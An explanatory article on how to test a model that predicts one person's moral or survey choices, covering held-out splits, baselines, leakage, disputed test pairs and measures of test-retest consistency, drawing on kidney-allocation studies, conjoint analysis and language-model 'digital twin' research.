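# Testing a model of one person's values against held-out choices and the person's own consistency

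## What it means to test a model of one person's values

A value model is any model meant to predict what one person would choose or judge right. Market researchers build such models to forecast which product a customer will buy. Social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents, and some developers of AI tools want them so that, for example, a system for allocating scarce medical resources reflects the moral judgments of the people it affects. In the basic test, the model predicts decisions that the person has already made but that were withheld from the model, and the tester counts how many predictions match.

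Suppose one donated kidney is available and two patients need it. A woman reads a short description of each patient and chooses who should get the kidney, and she does this for several hundred pairs of patients. A researcher fits a model to all but 100 of her choices, then has it predict those 100. It gets 78 right. The 100 are held-out choices, which are decisions the person made that were not used to fit the model, so that they could be used to test it. The researcher needs them because a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce any set of answers used to build it, whether or not it has learned anything about the person.

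Whether 78 is a good score depends on two other numbers. The first is the baseline, which is the score of a prediction that uses little or nothing about the person. Suppose most people agree about most of these pairs, so that a stranger could predict the woman's choice 77 times in 100 by naming the patient the majority picks. The baseline is then 77, and a model that scores 78 has learned almost nothing specific to her. If the pairs are so divisive that the majority's answer does no better than a coin toss, the baseline is 50, and a model that scores 78 has learned a good deal about her.

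The other number, the ceiling, is the highest score any model could be expected to reach, given how much her answers vary. If she would give her usual answer to pairs like these 80 times in 100, the ceiling is 80, because a model can do no better on average than to predict her usual answer every time. With a baseline of 50 and a ceiling of 80, the model's score of 78 is 28 points above the baseline, out of a possible 30. With a baseline of 77 and a ceiling of 98, the same score is 1 point above the baseline, out of a possible 21.

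### The two main kinds of value model

The older kind is a set of weights fitted to the person's own choices. A standard version is the Bradley-Terry model, which Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, applied to people who had settled kidney dilemmas over a series of sessions. In one of their studies each fictional patient had four features: the decades of life the transplant would add, the number of child dependents, the drinks per day before diagnosis, and the number of past serious crimes. The model gives each feature a weight, separately for each participant. Multiply a patient's features by their weights, add up the results, and you have that patient's score. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds that the person chooses patient A:

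log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A, a₁ and b₁ are the values of the first feature for patients A and B, and β₁ is the weight this person puts on that feature. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds mean the person is more likely to choose A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one participant's weights are 1.2 for each decade of life gained and 0.5 for each child dependent. Patient A would gain two decades and has no dependents; patient B would gain one decade and has two. The differences are +1 and −2, so the log-odds of choosing A are 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.2. That is a probability of about 0.55, so the model narrowly predicts A. If B had no dependents, the log-odds would be 1.2, a probability of about 0.77. To fit the model, a regression searches for the weights that make the person's recorded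 choices as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that a drink counts the same whichever patient drank it, and that each feature contributes its amount regardless of the others. Someone who looks at dependents only when the two patients would gain about the same number of years breaks the second assumption, and a set of weights will describe her badly. More flexible models can represent a rule like hers, but they generally need more choices to learn from. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted random forests, a more flexible kind of model that combines many branching decision rules.

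The newer kind of value model is a language model that takes as input what the person has said about herself. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, producing transcripts that averaged about 6,500 words. To predict a participant's answer to a survey question, the researchers instructed a language model to imitate her and included her transcript, her answers to other questions, or both in the prompt. They left out the answer they wanted to predict. This basic version does not change the language model's parameters, so everything specific to the person is in the prompt.

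A weighted model fitted to one person uses only that person's choices, so it needs a fair number of them, and it can predict only decisions described in the same features. A language model can take almost any question in ordinary words. Its training already includes a great deal about how people in general answer such questions, so it can score well with very little information about this person. The baseline matters for both kinds of model, but it is easier to be misled by a language model's score.

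### What counts as a right answer

The test treats the person's recorded answer as the truth. If the woman gave the kidney to patient A, then "A" is correct, whether or not the choice was wise or fair. A model that predicted every decision of a careless or cruel person would get a perfect score. The wording of the question also determines what the answer is evidence of. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, but a participant might actually give it to a different patient.

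A model can predict a person's judgments much better than it predicts the right answers. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality-test profiles to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted formula to each psychologist's ratings. For the typical psychologist, the formula's output correlated about 0.77 with the ratings. Against the patients' actual diagnoses, the typical psychologist's ratings correlated only 0.28 and the typical formula's 0.31. Goldberg attributed the formula's slight advantage to its applying the psychologist's strategy every time, without the boredom, fatigue and distraction that made the psychologist's own ratings vary.

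A test of a value model measures only the equivalent of the 0.77, because most moral choices have no diagnosis to look up and so nobody can compute the other two figures. If the woman picks B in a lapse of attention and the model predicts A, the prediction therefore counts as an error, even if she would have picked A on a better day.

One recorded answer cannot show why the model missed. The model may have the participant's weights wrong, or it may have them right and she usually favours A but happened to pick B that morning. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who one day wants medical resources spread equitably across hospitals and the next day wants them used to treat as many patients as possible, although nothing relevant has changed. A survey that asked the doctor only once would record either view as settled. Their own participants changed their answers to divisive kidney cases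 roughly 10 to 18% of the time, which is often enough to matter. In the worked example above, if the participant chooses A with a probability of 0.55, even a model with exactly her weights will miss about 45 out of every 100 such pairs. The fitted probability cannot separate the two explanations either, because a feature that she cares about and the formula leaves out produces the same scatter as inconsistency. Asking her the same question several more times can separate them. If she picks B every time, the model is wrong about her, but if her answers vary, much of the error comes from her own inconsistency.

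### Where the method comes from

Psychologists were fitting weights to individual people's judgments by the 1950s. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) described how to do this for clinicians. The researcher treats a judgment as a weighted sum of the information in front of the clinician, estimates the weights by regression, and assesses the formula by how accurately it predicts the judgments. Hoffman did not claim that the formula reproduced the clinician's thinking. He also saw that a clinician's inconsistency would lower the formula's accuracy. He argued that if a clinician does add up the information, the correlation between formula and judgments will come close to 1 once the researcher corrects it for unreliability.

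The name for this, policy capturing, came from the US Air Force's personnel laboratory at Lackland Air Force Base in the early 1960s. Joe Ward, who worked there, recalls in messages in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022) that the Air Force wanted to assign people to jobs so as to get the most value overall, but nobody could say what each person was worth in each job. The counselors who made the assignments presumably had some idea, so the laboratory proposed to fit regression formulas to their judgments and use the predictions to fill in the missing values. Policy capturing is a closer precursor of the value model than the related tradition of judgment analysis, because it models only the judge, while judgment analysis also models the facts the judge is trying to get right.

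Goldberg reported in 1970 that, for many kinds of clinical decision, a simple weighted formula predicts a judge's decisions about as well as the judge's own reliability allows. Reliability is the share of variance in a person's answers that repeats from one occasion to the next. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks, in which each participant made 88 judgments on average, and found a mean correlation of 0.80 between people's judgments and the formulas fitted to them. That figure mostly describes judgments used to fit the formulas, so it is better evidence that people judge in a regular way than that a formula will predict new cases well.

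Conjoint analysis, a market-research method that infers a consumer's weights from choices or ratings, has been widely used since the early 1970s, and its practitioners paid more attention to how well their models predicted new cases. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, Green and Srinivasan's 1990 review of the field, reports that the average commercial study had people evaluate 16 products, described by eight attributes with three levels each. A model with a separate weight for every level needs 17 numbers (two per attribute and a constant), one more than there are evaluations, so it can match all 16 exactly and still be useless for predicting a seventeenth. Most of the validity studies in the review therefore have the model predict a person's ranking, or first choice, among products kept out of the fitting. The review also notes that models fitted to individuals predict significantly better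 than models fitted to a whole market, and that consumers are only moderately consistent, with a median reliability correlation of about 0.75 across more than 30 studies.

The trade's software manuals turned this into routine advice. Sawtooth Software's *Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Analysis Studies* recommends repeating at least one held-out task. Its example task is a choice among three credit cards with different fees, interest rates and credit lines. If a model predicts only 50% of the held-out choices, but people who see the same task twice repeat their own choice only 50% of the time, the manual suggests that the model may be doing about as well as it possibly could. The argument is good but too lenient on the model, because a model can predict a person's choices more often than she repeats them. Someone who picks her favourite card two times in three, and otherwise splits evenly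 between the other two, repeats her own answer only half the time, yet a model that always names the favourite is right two times in three.

In *Specifying Fixed or Holdout Tasks*, Sawtooth Software now prefers to test a model on respondents whose answers weren't used to fit it, because a client wants to know how the wider market will behave. That check is irrelevant to a model of one person, which has to be tested on her own held-out choices.

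Language models came to this topic through survey research. Most early simulations gave the model a generic persona, with traits such as age, sex and party, and had it answer as such a person might. Simulations of real individuals began with the interview study by Park and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024 and whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) knew of only two earlier studies of such "digital twins" when they surveyed the field in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They ran 19 new ones, building each twin from a participant's answers to 500 questions about personality, economic preferences, cognitive abilities and much else.

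The twins reached an accuracy of about 75% on a measure that gives partial credit based on how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the response scale. Random answers scored 63%. Twins given only a participant's demographic details did about as well as those given all 500 answers. The extra answers did make the twins better at tracking how participants differed from one another, but this barely showed in the accuracy figure.

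## Choosing the decisions to withhold

The tester first has to choose which of the person's decisions to give the model and which to withhold for the test. Suppose a woman has decided kidney cases in five sessions over two weeks and has also answered a long survey about politics, religion and family. The tester could withhold a random fifth of her answers, every answer on one topic, everything from the last session, or one whole kind of task. The same model would probably score differently on each split, because some splits leave the withheld choices much more similar to what the model has seen.

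### Four ways to split a person's decisions

Withholding a random sample of decisions is the simplest method and usually gives the highest score. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of kidney allocation, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected choices from just over 400 people in three to five sessions each. They fitted models to a random 80% of each participant's choices and tested them on the other 20%. Each held-out choice therefore closely resembles some of the choices used for fitting, which were described by the same eight features and made during the same few days. A high score shows that the model can predict decisions similar to those it was fitted to. That is good evidence if the model will be used to finish a long queue of similar cases, but weaker evidence for any other use.

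With survey answers, researchers often hide a single question and leave everything else in. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, did this with about 175 answers per person from a survey of Europeans over 50. Park and colleagues similarly gave their language model a participant's answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire, removing only the questions they were about to ask. The problem is that the questions most closely related to the hidden one stay in. For example, if the hidden question asks whether sex before marriage is wrong, the model can still read what the participant said about sex between people in their early teens.

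Splitting by topic also withholds questions closely related to the one being predicted. Park and colleagues describe a version that withholds the whole survey section containing the question, and they always split their 44-item personality questionnaire this way. To predict an answer about extraversion, they withheld every answer about extraversion, since the items for one trait are largely different ways of asking the same thing. A model that still predicts well is using information about the missing topic from the person's other answers.

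A split by time uses earlier decisions to predict later ones. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each single session and tracked its errors over the following sessions in blocks of ten choices. For the 153 participants who were least consistent, both in their answers to repeated pairs and in the models fitted to each session, errors grew significantly with distance from the fitting session in three of the four comparisons. The rise was smaller for everyone else. A random split cannot reveal this drift because it puts choices from every session in both the fitting and test data. A split by time is therefore better for a model that will be used for months after the interview, although two weeks of data are weak evidence about a year.

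Splitting by type of task is usually the hardest test. Participants in the Stanford study also played five economic games for real money. Their long interviews and survey answers had helped with predicting answers to survey questions, but for the games they were no more useful than a few demographic details. Testing on a second survey is a similar approach, but it requires the same person to have answered both surveys. Garzón and colleagues gave their simulated respondents questions from a European Union poll on financial literacy, but because the poll reports only national figures, they could check the answers only at the country level.

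The split should resemble the model's intended use as closely as possible. A random split is fine if the model will predict decisions like those already collected. If it will be used on subjects the person has never discussed, its score on a random split probably overestimates how accurate it will be there.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in the model's input that gives away the answer to a test question. For a model fitted to choices, the simplest example is a repeated question. Keswani and colleagues showed six of their kidney pairs twice in every session to see whether participants would make the same choice both times. If a tester splits data like these at random, one copy of a pair can end up in the fitting data and the other in the test, so all copies of a pair need to go on the same side of the split.

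An interview is harder to check because the participant can reveal an answer at any point in two hours of talk. Park and colleagues had planned to score their simulations on all 177 survey questions, but some of these were nearly identical to interview questions. For example, both the survey and the interview asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year during the participant's childhood. So the researchers paired every survey question with every interview question, which made 54,694 pairs, and had GPT-4.1 rate each pair's similarity from 0 to 100 and label the two questions same or different.

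The model flagged 24 survey questions, and the researchers confirmed each by hand. They then checked the pairings for which the model's output was uncertain and found two more questions. Finally, a hired coder classified 500 pairings, a sample weighted towards the uncertain ones. The coder agreed with 21 of the 24 flags and found one question the model had missed. The team removed all 27 questions and scored the simulations on the remaining 150.

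Most of the 27 removed questions were about plain facts such as education, marital status and religion. One was about the participant's star sign, which the interviewer never asked about but which follows from the date of birth. The simulation built from interviews scored 72.4% on all 177 questions and 69.4% on the remaining 150, which implies that it got about 89% of the removed questions right.

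This procedure compares questions with questions, and people often answer a question that nobody has asked. Someone talking about her health may mention that she is too disabled to work, which settles a survey item about employment. To see how much of this remained, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and label, for each of the 150 remaining questions, whether the participant had stated the answer, implied it, or done neither. The participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten, and had stated or implied it for about four in ten. The figures vary a great deal with the kind of question:

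| Kind of survey question | Answer stated in the interview | Answer stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviours | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |
| All 150 questions | 10.5% | 41.4% |

The rows on attitudes matter most for a value model, and participants had almost never stated those answers outright. The overall figure of one in ten comes mainly from questions about facts. The labels call for some caution because the same model judged what a transcript implied and made the predictions. "Implied" here means roughly "inferable by Claude Opus 5.5", and another reader might label some answers differently.

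The survey answers contained more hints than the interviews. The researchers compared the survey's questions with one another and found no two that meant the same thing. Yet a participant's other answers stated the hidden one in 5.5% of cases and stated or implied it in 54.8%. Nearly all the cases in which the hidden answer was stated came from pairs of questions where one answer determines the other, such as two questions about a spouse. A screen for similar wording will miss such pairs, so a tester also has to look for answers that depend on each other.

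Whether answers drawn from the transcript should count against the model depends on what the score is for. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so the model could infer that they had no supervisor at work. Another described herself as liberal on almost everything, which suggests a view on the death penalty. If the model will always have the transcript when it is used, and will mostly face questions like these, it can legitimately find the answers there. But a correct answer copied from the transcript is no evidence that the model can work out what someone would decide in a case they have never talked about. Inferring a view on the death penalty from "liberal" is closer to what a value model is for, though it may show only that the model has learned what liberals tend to think.

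A useful check is whether the model would have the same information when the person faces a decision she has not yet made. It would have what she said about her politics, but not a second copy of the test pair or her answer to a follow-up question that she saw only because of how she answered the hidden one, since those exist only because she has already taken the test.

When it is unclear whether the input gives away an answer, the tester can report separate scores for answers that the input states, implies or leaves open. Park and colleagues found that on questions whose answers the participants had neither stated nor implied, the simulation given interviews scored 5 percentage points higher than one given only demographic details. So leakage and easy inference explain only part of the interviews' advantage.

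Testers can also leak answers when they choose prompts and settings. If someone tries a dozen prompts on a woman's 100 held-out choices and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. Park and colleagues chose their prompt and settings on 64 participants who then stayed in the main evaluation, but the settings barely affected accuracy, and leaving those participants out changed no score by more than 0.07 percentage points. A single person provides much less data, so luck can affect the score more. It is therefore safer to use one batch of her choices to compare versions and leave another untouched until the final test.

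### Decisions that almost any model gets right

Even without leakage, a test can make a model look better than it is, because many decisions are easy to predict. For example, suppose we have two models of the woman who allocates kidneys. The first gives a weight of 2 to each decade of life gained and 1 to each dependent child, and the second reverses these weights. We assume that the first model is exactly right about her and, for now, that she never wavers.

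Now test both models on 100 pairs. In 80 of them, one patient would gain more years and also has more dependents. Any model with two positive weights picks that patient, so the second model gets all 80 right although it has her priorities backwards. The other 20 pairs are trade-offs: patient A would gain *x* more decades, and patient B has *y* more dependents. The first model chooses A when 2*x* > *y*, and the second chooses A when *x* > 2*y*. They therefore disagree only when

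*y*/2 < *x* < 2*y*,

which means that neither patient's advantage is more than twice the other's. If 8 of the 20 trade-offs fall outside that range, the models agree on those too. The wrong model scores 88 out of 100.

Drawing the pairs at random still produces many on which the two models agree. If a tester draws both features evenly and independently from equal ranges, one patient will be ahead on both in half of the pairs, and the models will agree on about 79 pairs in 100. Adding features makes it rare for one patient to be ahead on all of them. With the eight features that Keswani and colleagues used, this would happen in only 1 random pair in 128, ignoring ties. But for a participant who pays attention to just two of the eight, one patient will still be ahead on both in half of the pairs.

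The remedy is to include decisions on which rival models disagree. The rivals might be two versions of the same model, or a model and a baseline such as the majority's choice. Suppose they disagree on 100 pairs of options. If the person is perfectly consistent and the first model is right about their values, it will match all 100 of their choices and the second will match none.

Real people waver, though, and they waver more on pairs like these. The log-odds formula from the previous section shows how this lowers even the correct model's score. If patient A would gain one more decade and also has one more dependent, the log-odds of her choosing A are 2 + 1 = 3, a probability of about 95%. If the extra dependent belongs to patient B, the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, or about 73%. On 100 pairs of this second sort, the expected number of correct predictions is 73 for the first model and 27 for the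 second. That is a gap of 46 points, compared with 12 × (0.73 − 0.27), or between 5 and 6 points, in the original test if its 12 disputed pairs were all of this sort. The new test is therefore far better at telling the models apart, but the correct model's expected score is only 73.

The repeated pairs in the kidney study support this. In two of them, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other patient. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Participants gave the same answer each time much more reliably on the first two pairs than on the other four.

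A tester can make the woman's answers more consistent by raising the stakes on both sides. With two extra decades against two extra dependents, the models still disagree, but her log-odds of choosing A rise to 2, or about 88%. This assumes that the formula holds for larger differences, which the tester would have to check. Raising the stakes works poorly when the models are similar. A model with weights of 1.5 and 1 disagrees with the correct one only when the advantage in dependents is between 1.5 and 2 times the advantage in decades. In that range, for a difference of one decade, the woman's log-odds are at most 0.5, or about 62%. Her answers are then close to coin flips, so the tester needs many of them to tell two similar models apart.

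Disputed pairs should not make up the whole test either. They show which model is better, but they are a poor guide to how often it would be right in ordinary use, where many decisions are easy. The tester needs a second set, drawn to resemble the cases the model will be used on, to estimate that accuracy.

### How conjoint analysts design held-out tasks

Market researchers have dealt with these problems for decades. Orme (2015), in *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, explains that Sawtooth Software's survey program adds two held-out tasks by default, mainly to encourage researchers to use some. He thinks two are probably only enough to reveal a major error, such as a mistake in coding the data.

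In *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?*, Chrzan (2015) used simulated shoppers' choices of tablet computers to test how many held-out tasks are needed to choose between models. He based the shoppers' preferences on those of 620 real respondents and added a realistic amount of random error, so he knew which model was true. The rival model left out an interaction between two features and wrongly assumed that the value of extra memory was linear. When these effects were medium-sized, two held-out tasks identified the true model 76% of the time, five tasks 87%, and fifteen tasks 97%. When the effects were small, two tasks did no better than chance, and even twenty identified the true model only 68% of the time.

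With medium effects, about a third of individual tasks favoured the wrong model, so a tester who happens to pick mostly those tasks will validate that model. Each task's result pooled answers from 310 simulated people. A test of one person's model has only her answers, so it will need many more tasks.

Held-out tasks can be the same for every respondent or vary from person to person. Fixed tasks let the analyst compare the model's forecast with the share of people who chose each option. In a test of one person, other people's answers to the same tasks also show what the majority would choose, which the baseline depends on. But a few fixed tasks test only a small part of the range of possible choices. For a survey of 600 people, Orme suggests a compromise in which four groups of 150 each get their own three held-out tasks, twelve in total. Sawtooth Software's own consultants don't use fixed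 held-out tasks very often, according to the manual for the company's *Lighthouse Studio*. The kidney study used six fixed pairs and drew the rest at random, a combination that suits a value model well.

Orme also advises against tasks in which everybody prefers the same option, for the reason given above. He avoids equally popular options too, because a simulator that guesses at random would forecast their shares correctly, and he recommends that three options attract roughly 50, 30 and 20% of respondents. A tester of one person's model should ignore the advice against equally popular options. Pairs that split the public evenly keep the baseline low, and the woman may be quite firm about a case that divides everyone else.

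Orme also recommends including tasks in which several options share a feature, because some people decide by a single strict rule. If a shopper insists on one brand, and each task contains exactly one product of that brand, a model that has learned only the brand will predict every choice. Similarly, if a woman deciding who should get a kidney always chooses the patient who drank less, the tester has to include pairs in which both patients drank the same amount to learn what else she cares about.

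The position of the held-out tasks in the questionnaire also matters. The first few answers are the noisiest, because people are still learning the task, and shoppers tend to rely on brand early and price later. Orme suggests spreading the held-out tasks evenly, for instance as the fourth, eighth and twelfth of sixteen.

Analysts who repeat a held-out task to check how consistent people are should show the options in a different order, as Orme advises. Otherwise, a respondent who clicks the same position every time will look perfectly consistent. Keswani and colleagues shuffled both the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left in their repeated pairs, so that participants would be less likely to recognise a case and recall their earlier answer.

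## Measuring how consistently the person answers

To judge whether 78 correct predictions out of 100 is a good score, a tester has to know how often the woman who made the choices would make the same ones again. The tester measures this by asking her some of the questions a second time. The result depends a good deal on which questions the tester repeats and how long they wait.

### Designing the retest

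Repeating a random sample of the held-out choices is best, because people are much more consistent on some questions than on others. In one of their kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy pairs of patients and about 87% on divisive ones. If the tester repeats only easy pairs, the woman will look more consistent than she is on the choices the model has to predict.

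Measuring one person's consistency takes more repeated questions than measuring a group's average. If she would repeat a share *p* of her answers and the tester repeats *n* questions, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* = 0.85, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 20 questions and 3.6 points with 100. For the same number of extra answers, asking many questions twice measures her overall consistency better than asking a few questions many times. Asking one question many times is useful for finding out whether she wavers on that question.

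After a short wait, the woman may remember her earlier answer and repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. If the wait is long, she may have changed her mind, so agreement falls even though both answers reported her view accurately. Most of the studies below wait about a week or two. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, questioned people at intervals of six to eight days, and Park and colleagues waited two weeks. The General Social Survey has gone back to panels of respondents every two years.

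Being interviewed once can also change what someone says later. In *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) used the survey's 2006, 2008 and 2010 interviews and found convincing evidence that earlier participation biased later answers to at least some questions. Even after two years, then, a retest can reflect the effect of the first interview as well as the person's own consistency.

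One option is to repeat some questions within a single session and others across sessions. Few people change their minds about kidney allocation in twenty minutes, so a different answer within a session is nearly always noise. But people also remember their earlier answers best within a session, and may repeat them for that reason. If the woman agrees with herself 90% of the time within a session and 80% of the time a week later, the difference could come from forgetting her earlier answers or from changing her mind.

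Shuffling the layout makes a repeated question harder to recognise, but it also lowers the measured consistency of someone who chooses by position. If the woman picks the patient on the left whenever she can't decide, swapping the sides at random lowers her agreement on those pairs from 100% to about 50%. The lower figure is the right one to use for a value model, because a preference for the left side of a screen is not a moral view. For dilemmas told as stories, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong replaced the characters' names between sittings with names matched for gender, ethnicity and length.

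Both kidney studies also excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, such as a pair in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life. This removes careless answers, which raises the measured consistency. A tester who filters the retest this way should filter the held-out choices too. Otherwise the model is tested on careless answers that were excluded from the consistency measurement.

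### Four measures of consistency

The simplest measure is test-retest agreement, the share of questions that a person answers the same way when asked again. If the woman answers 50 questions twice and gives the same answer to 43 of them, her test-retest agreement is 86%. On a rating scale, the tester has to decide what counts as the same answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people rate acts from 1 to 7, and 49% of ratings changed from the first week to the second, but only 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. Agreement was therefore 51% if only identical ratings count as the same, and 86% if ratings count as the same unless they cross the midpoint.

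Response stability is more useful when the tester asks the same question many times:

response stability = times she gave her most frequent answer / times she answered

If she picks patient A eight times out of ten, her response stability is 80%. With two options, it cannot fall below 50%. Keswani and colleagues' formula for response stability gives the share of answers that match the person's usual one, though at one point they describe it as the share that deviate from it.

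Response stability tends to be higher than test-retest agreement for the same behaviour. If eight of her ten answers are A and two are B, her stability is 80%. But only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers match, so two answers picked at random agree about 64% of the time.

The measure is also biased upwards when there are few repetitions. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has an expected stability of 75% over two answers, 66% over six and 62% over ten, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. Stability figures from studies with different numbers of repetitions are therefore risky to compare.

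Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose a man says yes to 90 of 100 questions on each of two occasions and gives the same answer to 92 of them. If he answered at random in those proportions, his answers would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so his kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.56. Someone who says yes to half the questions and also repeats 92 answers has a kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for a tendency to favor one answer, but not for easy questions. If "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels for two patients, a person will pick each about half the time, so even pairs with obvious answers give a high kappa.

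Test-retest correlation applies to ratings and measures whether high ratings the first time go with high ratings the second time. If the person rates four acts 1, 3, 4 and 6 one week and 2, 4, 5 and 7 the next, the correlation is 1, even though every rating changed.

Researchers usually calculate the retest correlation across people, one question at a time, so it depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how much each person wavers. Suppose wavering adds a variance of 1 to the ratings on every question. If people's usual ratings on a question have a variance of 3, the share of variance that repeats is 3/(3 + 1), so the expected correlation is 0.75. If their usual ratings have a variance of 1, the expected correlation is 0.5, even though people waver just as much. A group's retest correlation is therefore a poor guide to how consistent any one member is.

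### Repeated kidney decisions

In both kidney studies, participants saw 60 pairs of patients per session. Most pairs were generated at random, and six were repeated in every session. Boerstler and colleagues ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, showing each repeated pair once per session in their first study and twice in their second. Keswani and colleagues ran up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average.

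Many participants dropped out. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, who made up 19 of the 30 recruited for one sample and 52 of the 82 recruited for the other. Of the 1,410 participants in the later study, 404 completed three or more valid sessions and only 132 completed all five. The results therefore come from people willing to keep coming back to judge kidney patients, and others may well be less consistent.

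In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, response stability was between 99.0 and 99.6% on the three uncontroversial pairs, where more than 99% of choices went to the same patient. On the three controversial pairs it was 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9%. A rough calculation from these averages and their spread suggests that a participant who answered the same controversial pair twice would choose the same patient only about 80% of the time. The contrast was smaller in the first study, but only one of its three supposedly controversial pairs really divided people, and stability on that pair was 89.7%.

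Stability varied widely between participants. On the controversial pairs, it was 50% for some and 100% for others, and only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent on all six repeated pairs. An average from a study like this one therefore can't replace retesting the person being modeled.

Haste did not explain the inconsistency. When the researchers left out every answer given in under nine seconds, stability fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.1%. On the controversial pairs, participants took an average of 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Slips of the hand were also an unlikely cause. After each choice, a window showed who was about to get the kidney and let participants go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of cases on the repeated pairs.

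The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either. The patients differed on all five features in all three controversial pairs and in one uncontroversial pair, yet stability on that uncontroversial pair was 99%.

Close calls explained the inconsistency better. On the controversial pairs, stability was higher when the participant's fitted weights gave the two patients more widely separated scores, with a correlation of 0.43. This result is partly circular because the repeated answers were also used to fit the weights. If a participant splits her answers evenly on a pair, the fit will tend to give the two patients similar scores. Keswani and colleagues fitted their weights only to pairs they had not repeated, and still found that people were less stable on closer calls.

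In the later study, the average rate of change ranged from 6 to 20%, depending on the pair. People who weighed more features were less stable, and people who took longer were modestly less stable. In both studies, the researchers chose the six pairs to span a range of difficulty, so the averages describe those pairs, not kidney decisions in general.

### Moral dilemmas and survey attitudes

Other moral judgments are about as unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, most of them British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated whether the agent should do it, from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", and rated the same acts again about a week later:

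| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Changed rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| All six | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

People changed their ratings of the transplant dilemma least often, yet it has the second-lowest correlation, probably because most people gave it similar ratings. When ratings differ little between people, even a few changes can lower the correlation substantially. Ranking these questions by correlation alone would put one of the most consistently answered near the bottom.

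The instability was spread across many participants. Just over half crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, and most of those did so only once or twice. When a rating moved without touching or crossing the midpoint, it became more extreme only 45% of the time, so participants had not simply become more confident.

People's agreement with general moral principles is not clearly more stable than their verdicts on particular cases. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with short statements about values such as fairness, loyalty and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two retests. The test-retest correlations for the questionnaire's five scales ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in the one by Graham and colleagues and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the one by Curry and colleagues. Each scale combines several answers, which averages out some of the noise, so a single answer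 is probably less reliable than these figures suggest.

Political attitudes appear somewhat more stable, at least over short periods. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, reanalysed an American survey that asked people the same 14 questions on climate policy, taxes and similar issues ten days apart. Respondents switched sides of the midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Bang and colleagues treat the correlation between the two sets of answers as a lower bound on reliability, because some of the differences are real changes of opinion. That is reasonable if people have forgotten their first answers, but any answers they remember raise the correlation.

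The longest intervals come from the General Social Survey. In *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, Hout and Hastings (2016) estimated the reliability of 293 questions from panels interviewed three times between 2006 and 2014. Reliability was above 0.85 for 62 questions and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 71. The remaining 160 questions, or 55%, were at 0.70 or below, although Hout and Hastings say that most questions did well. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as the minimum for an adequate retest correlation, though that is only a convention.

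Facts about a person's background and religion were generally more reliable than opinions. Fifteen questions had a reliability below 0.40, and most of those were about racial and gender discrimination or racial stereotypes. Someone might particularly want a model of their values to be accurate on these subjects.

For at least 75 years, survey researchers have found that about a quarter of respondents answer differently when asked the same question twice, even when nothing relevant has changed and they don't remember the first time (Jenke and King, 2026, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*). Jenke and King blame neither people who have no real opinion nor badly written questions, the two explanations researchers have long disagreed about. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, they drew on 59 surveys, put the rate at about 23% within a single survey, and found that neither better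 wording nor stricter screening of respondents reduced it much.

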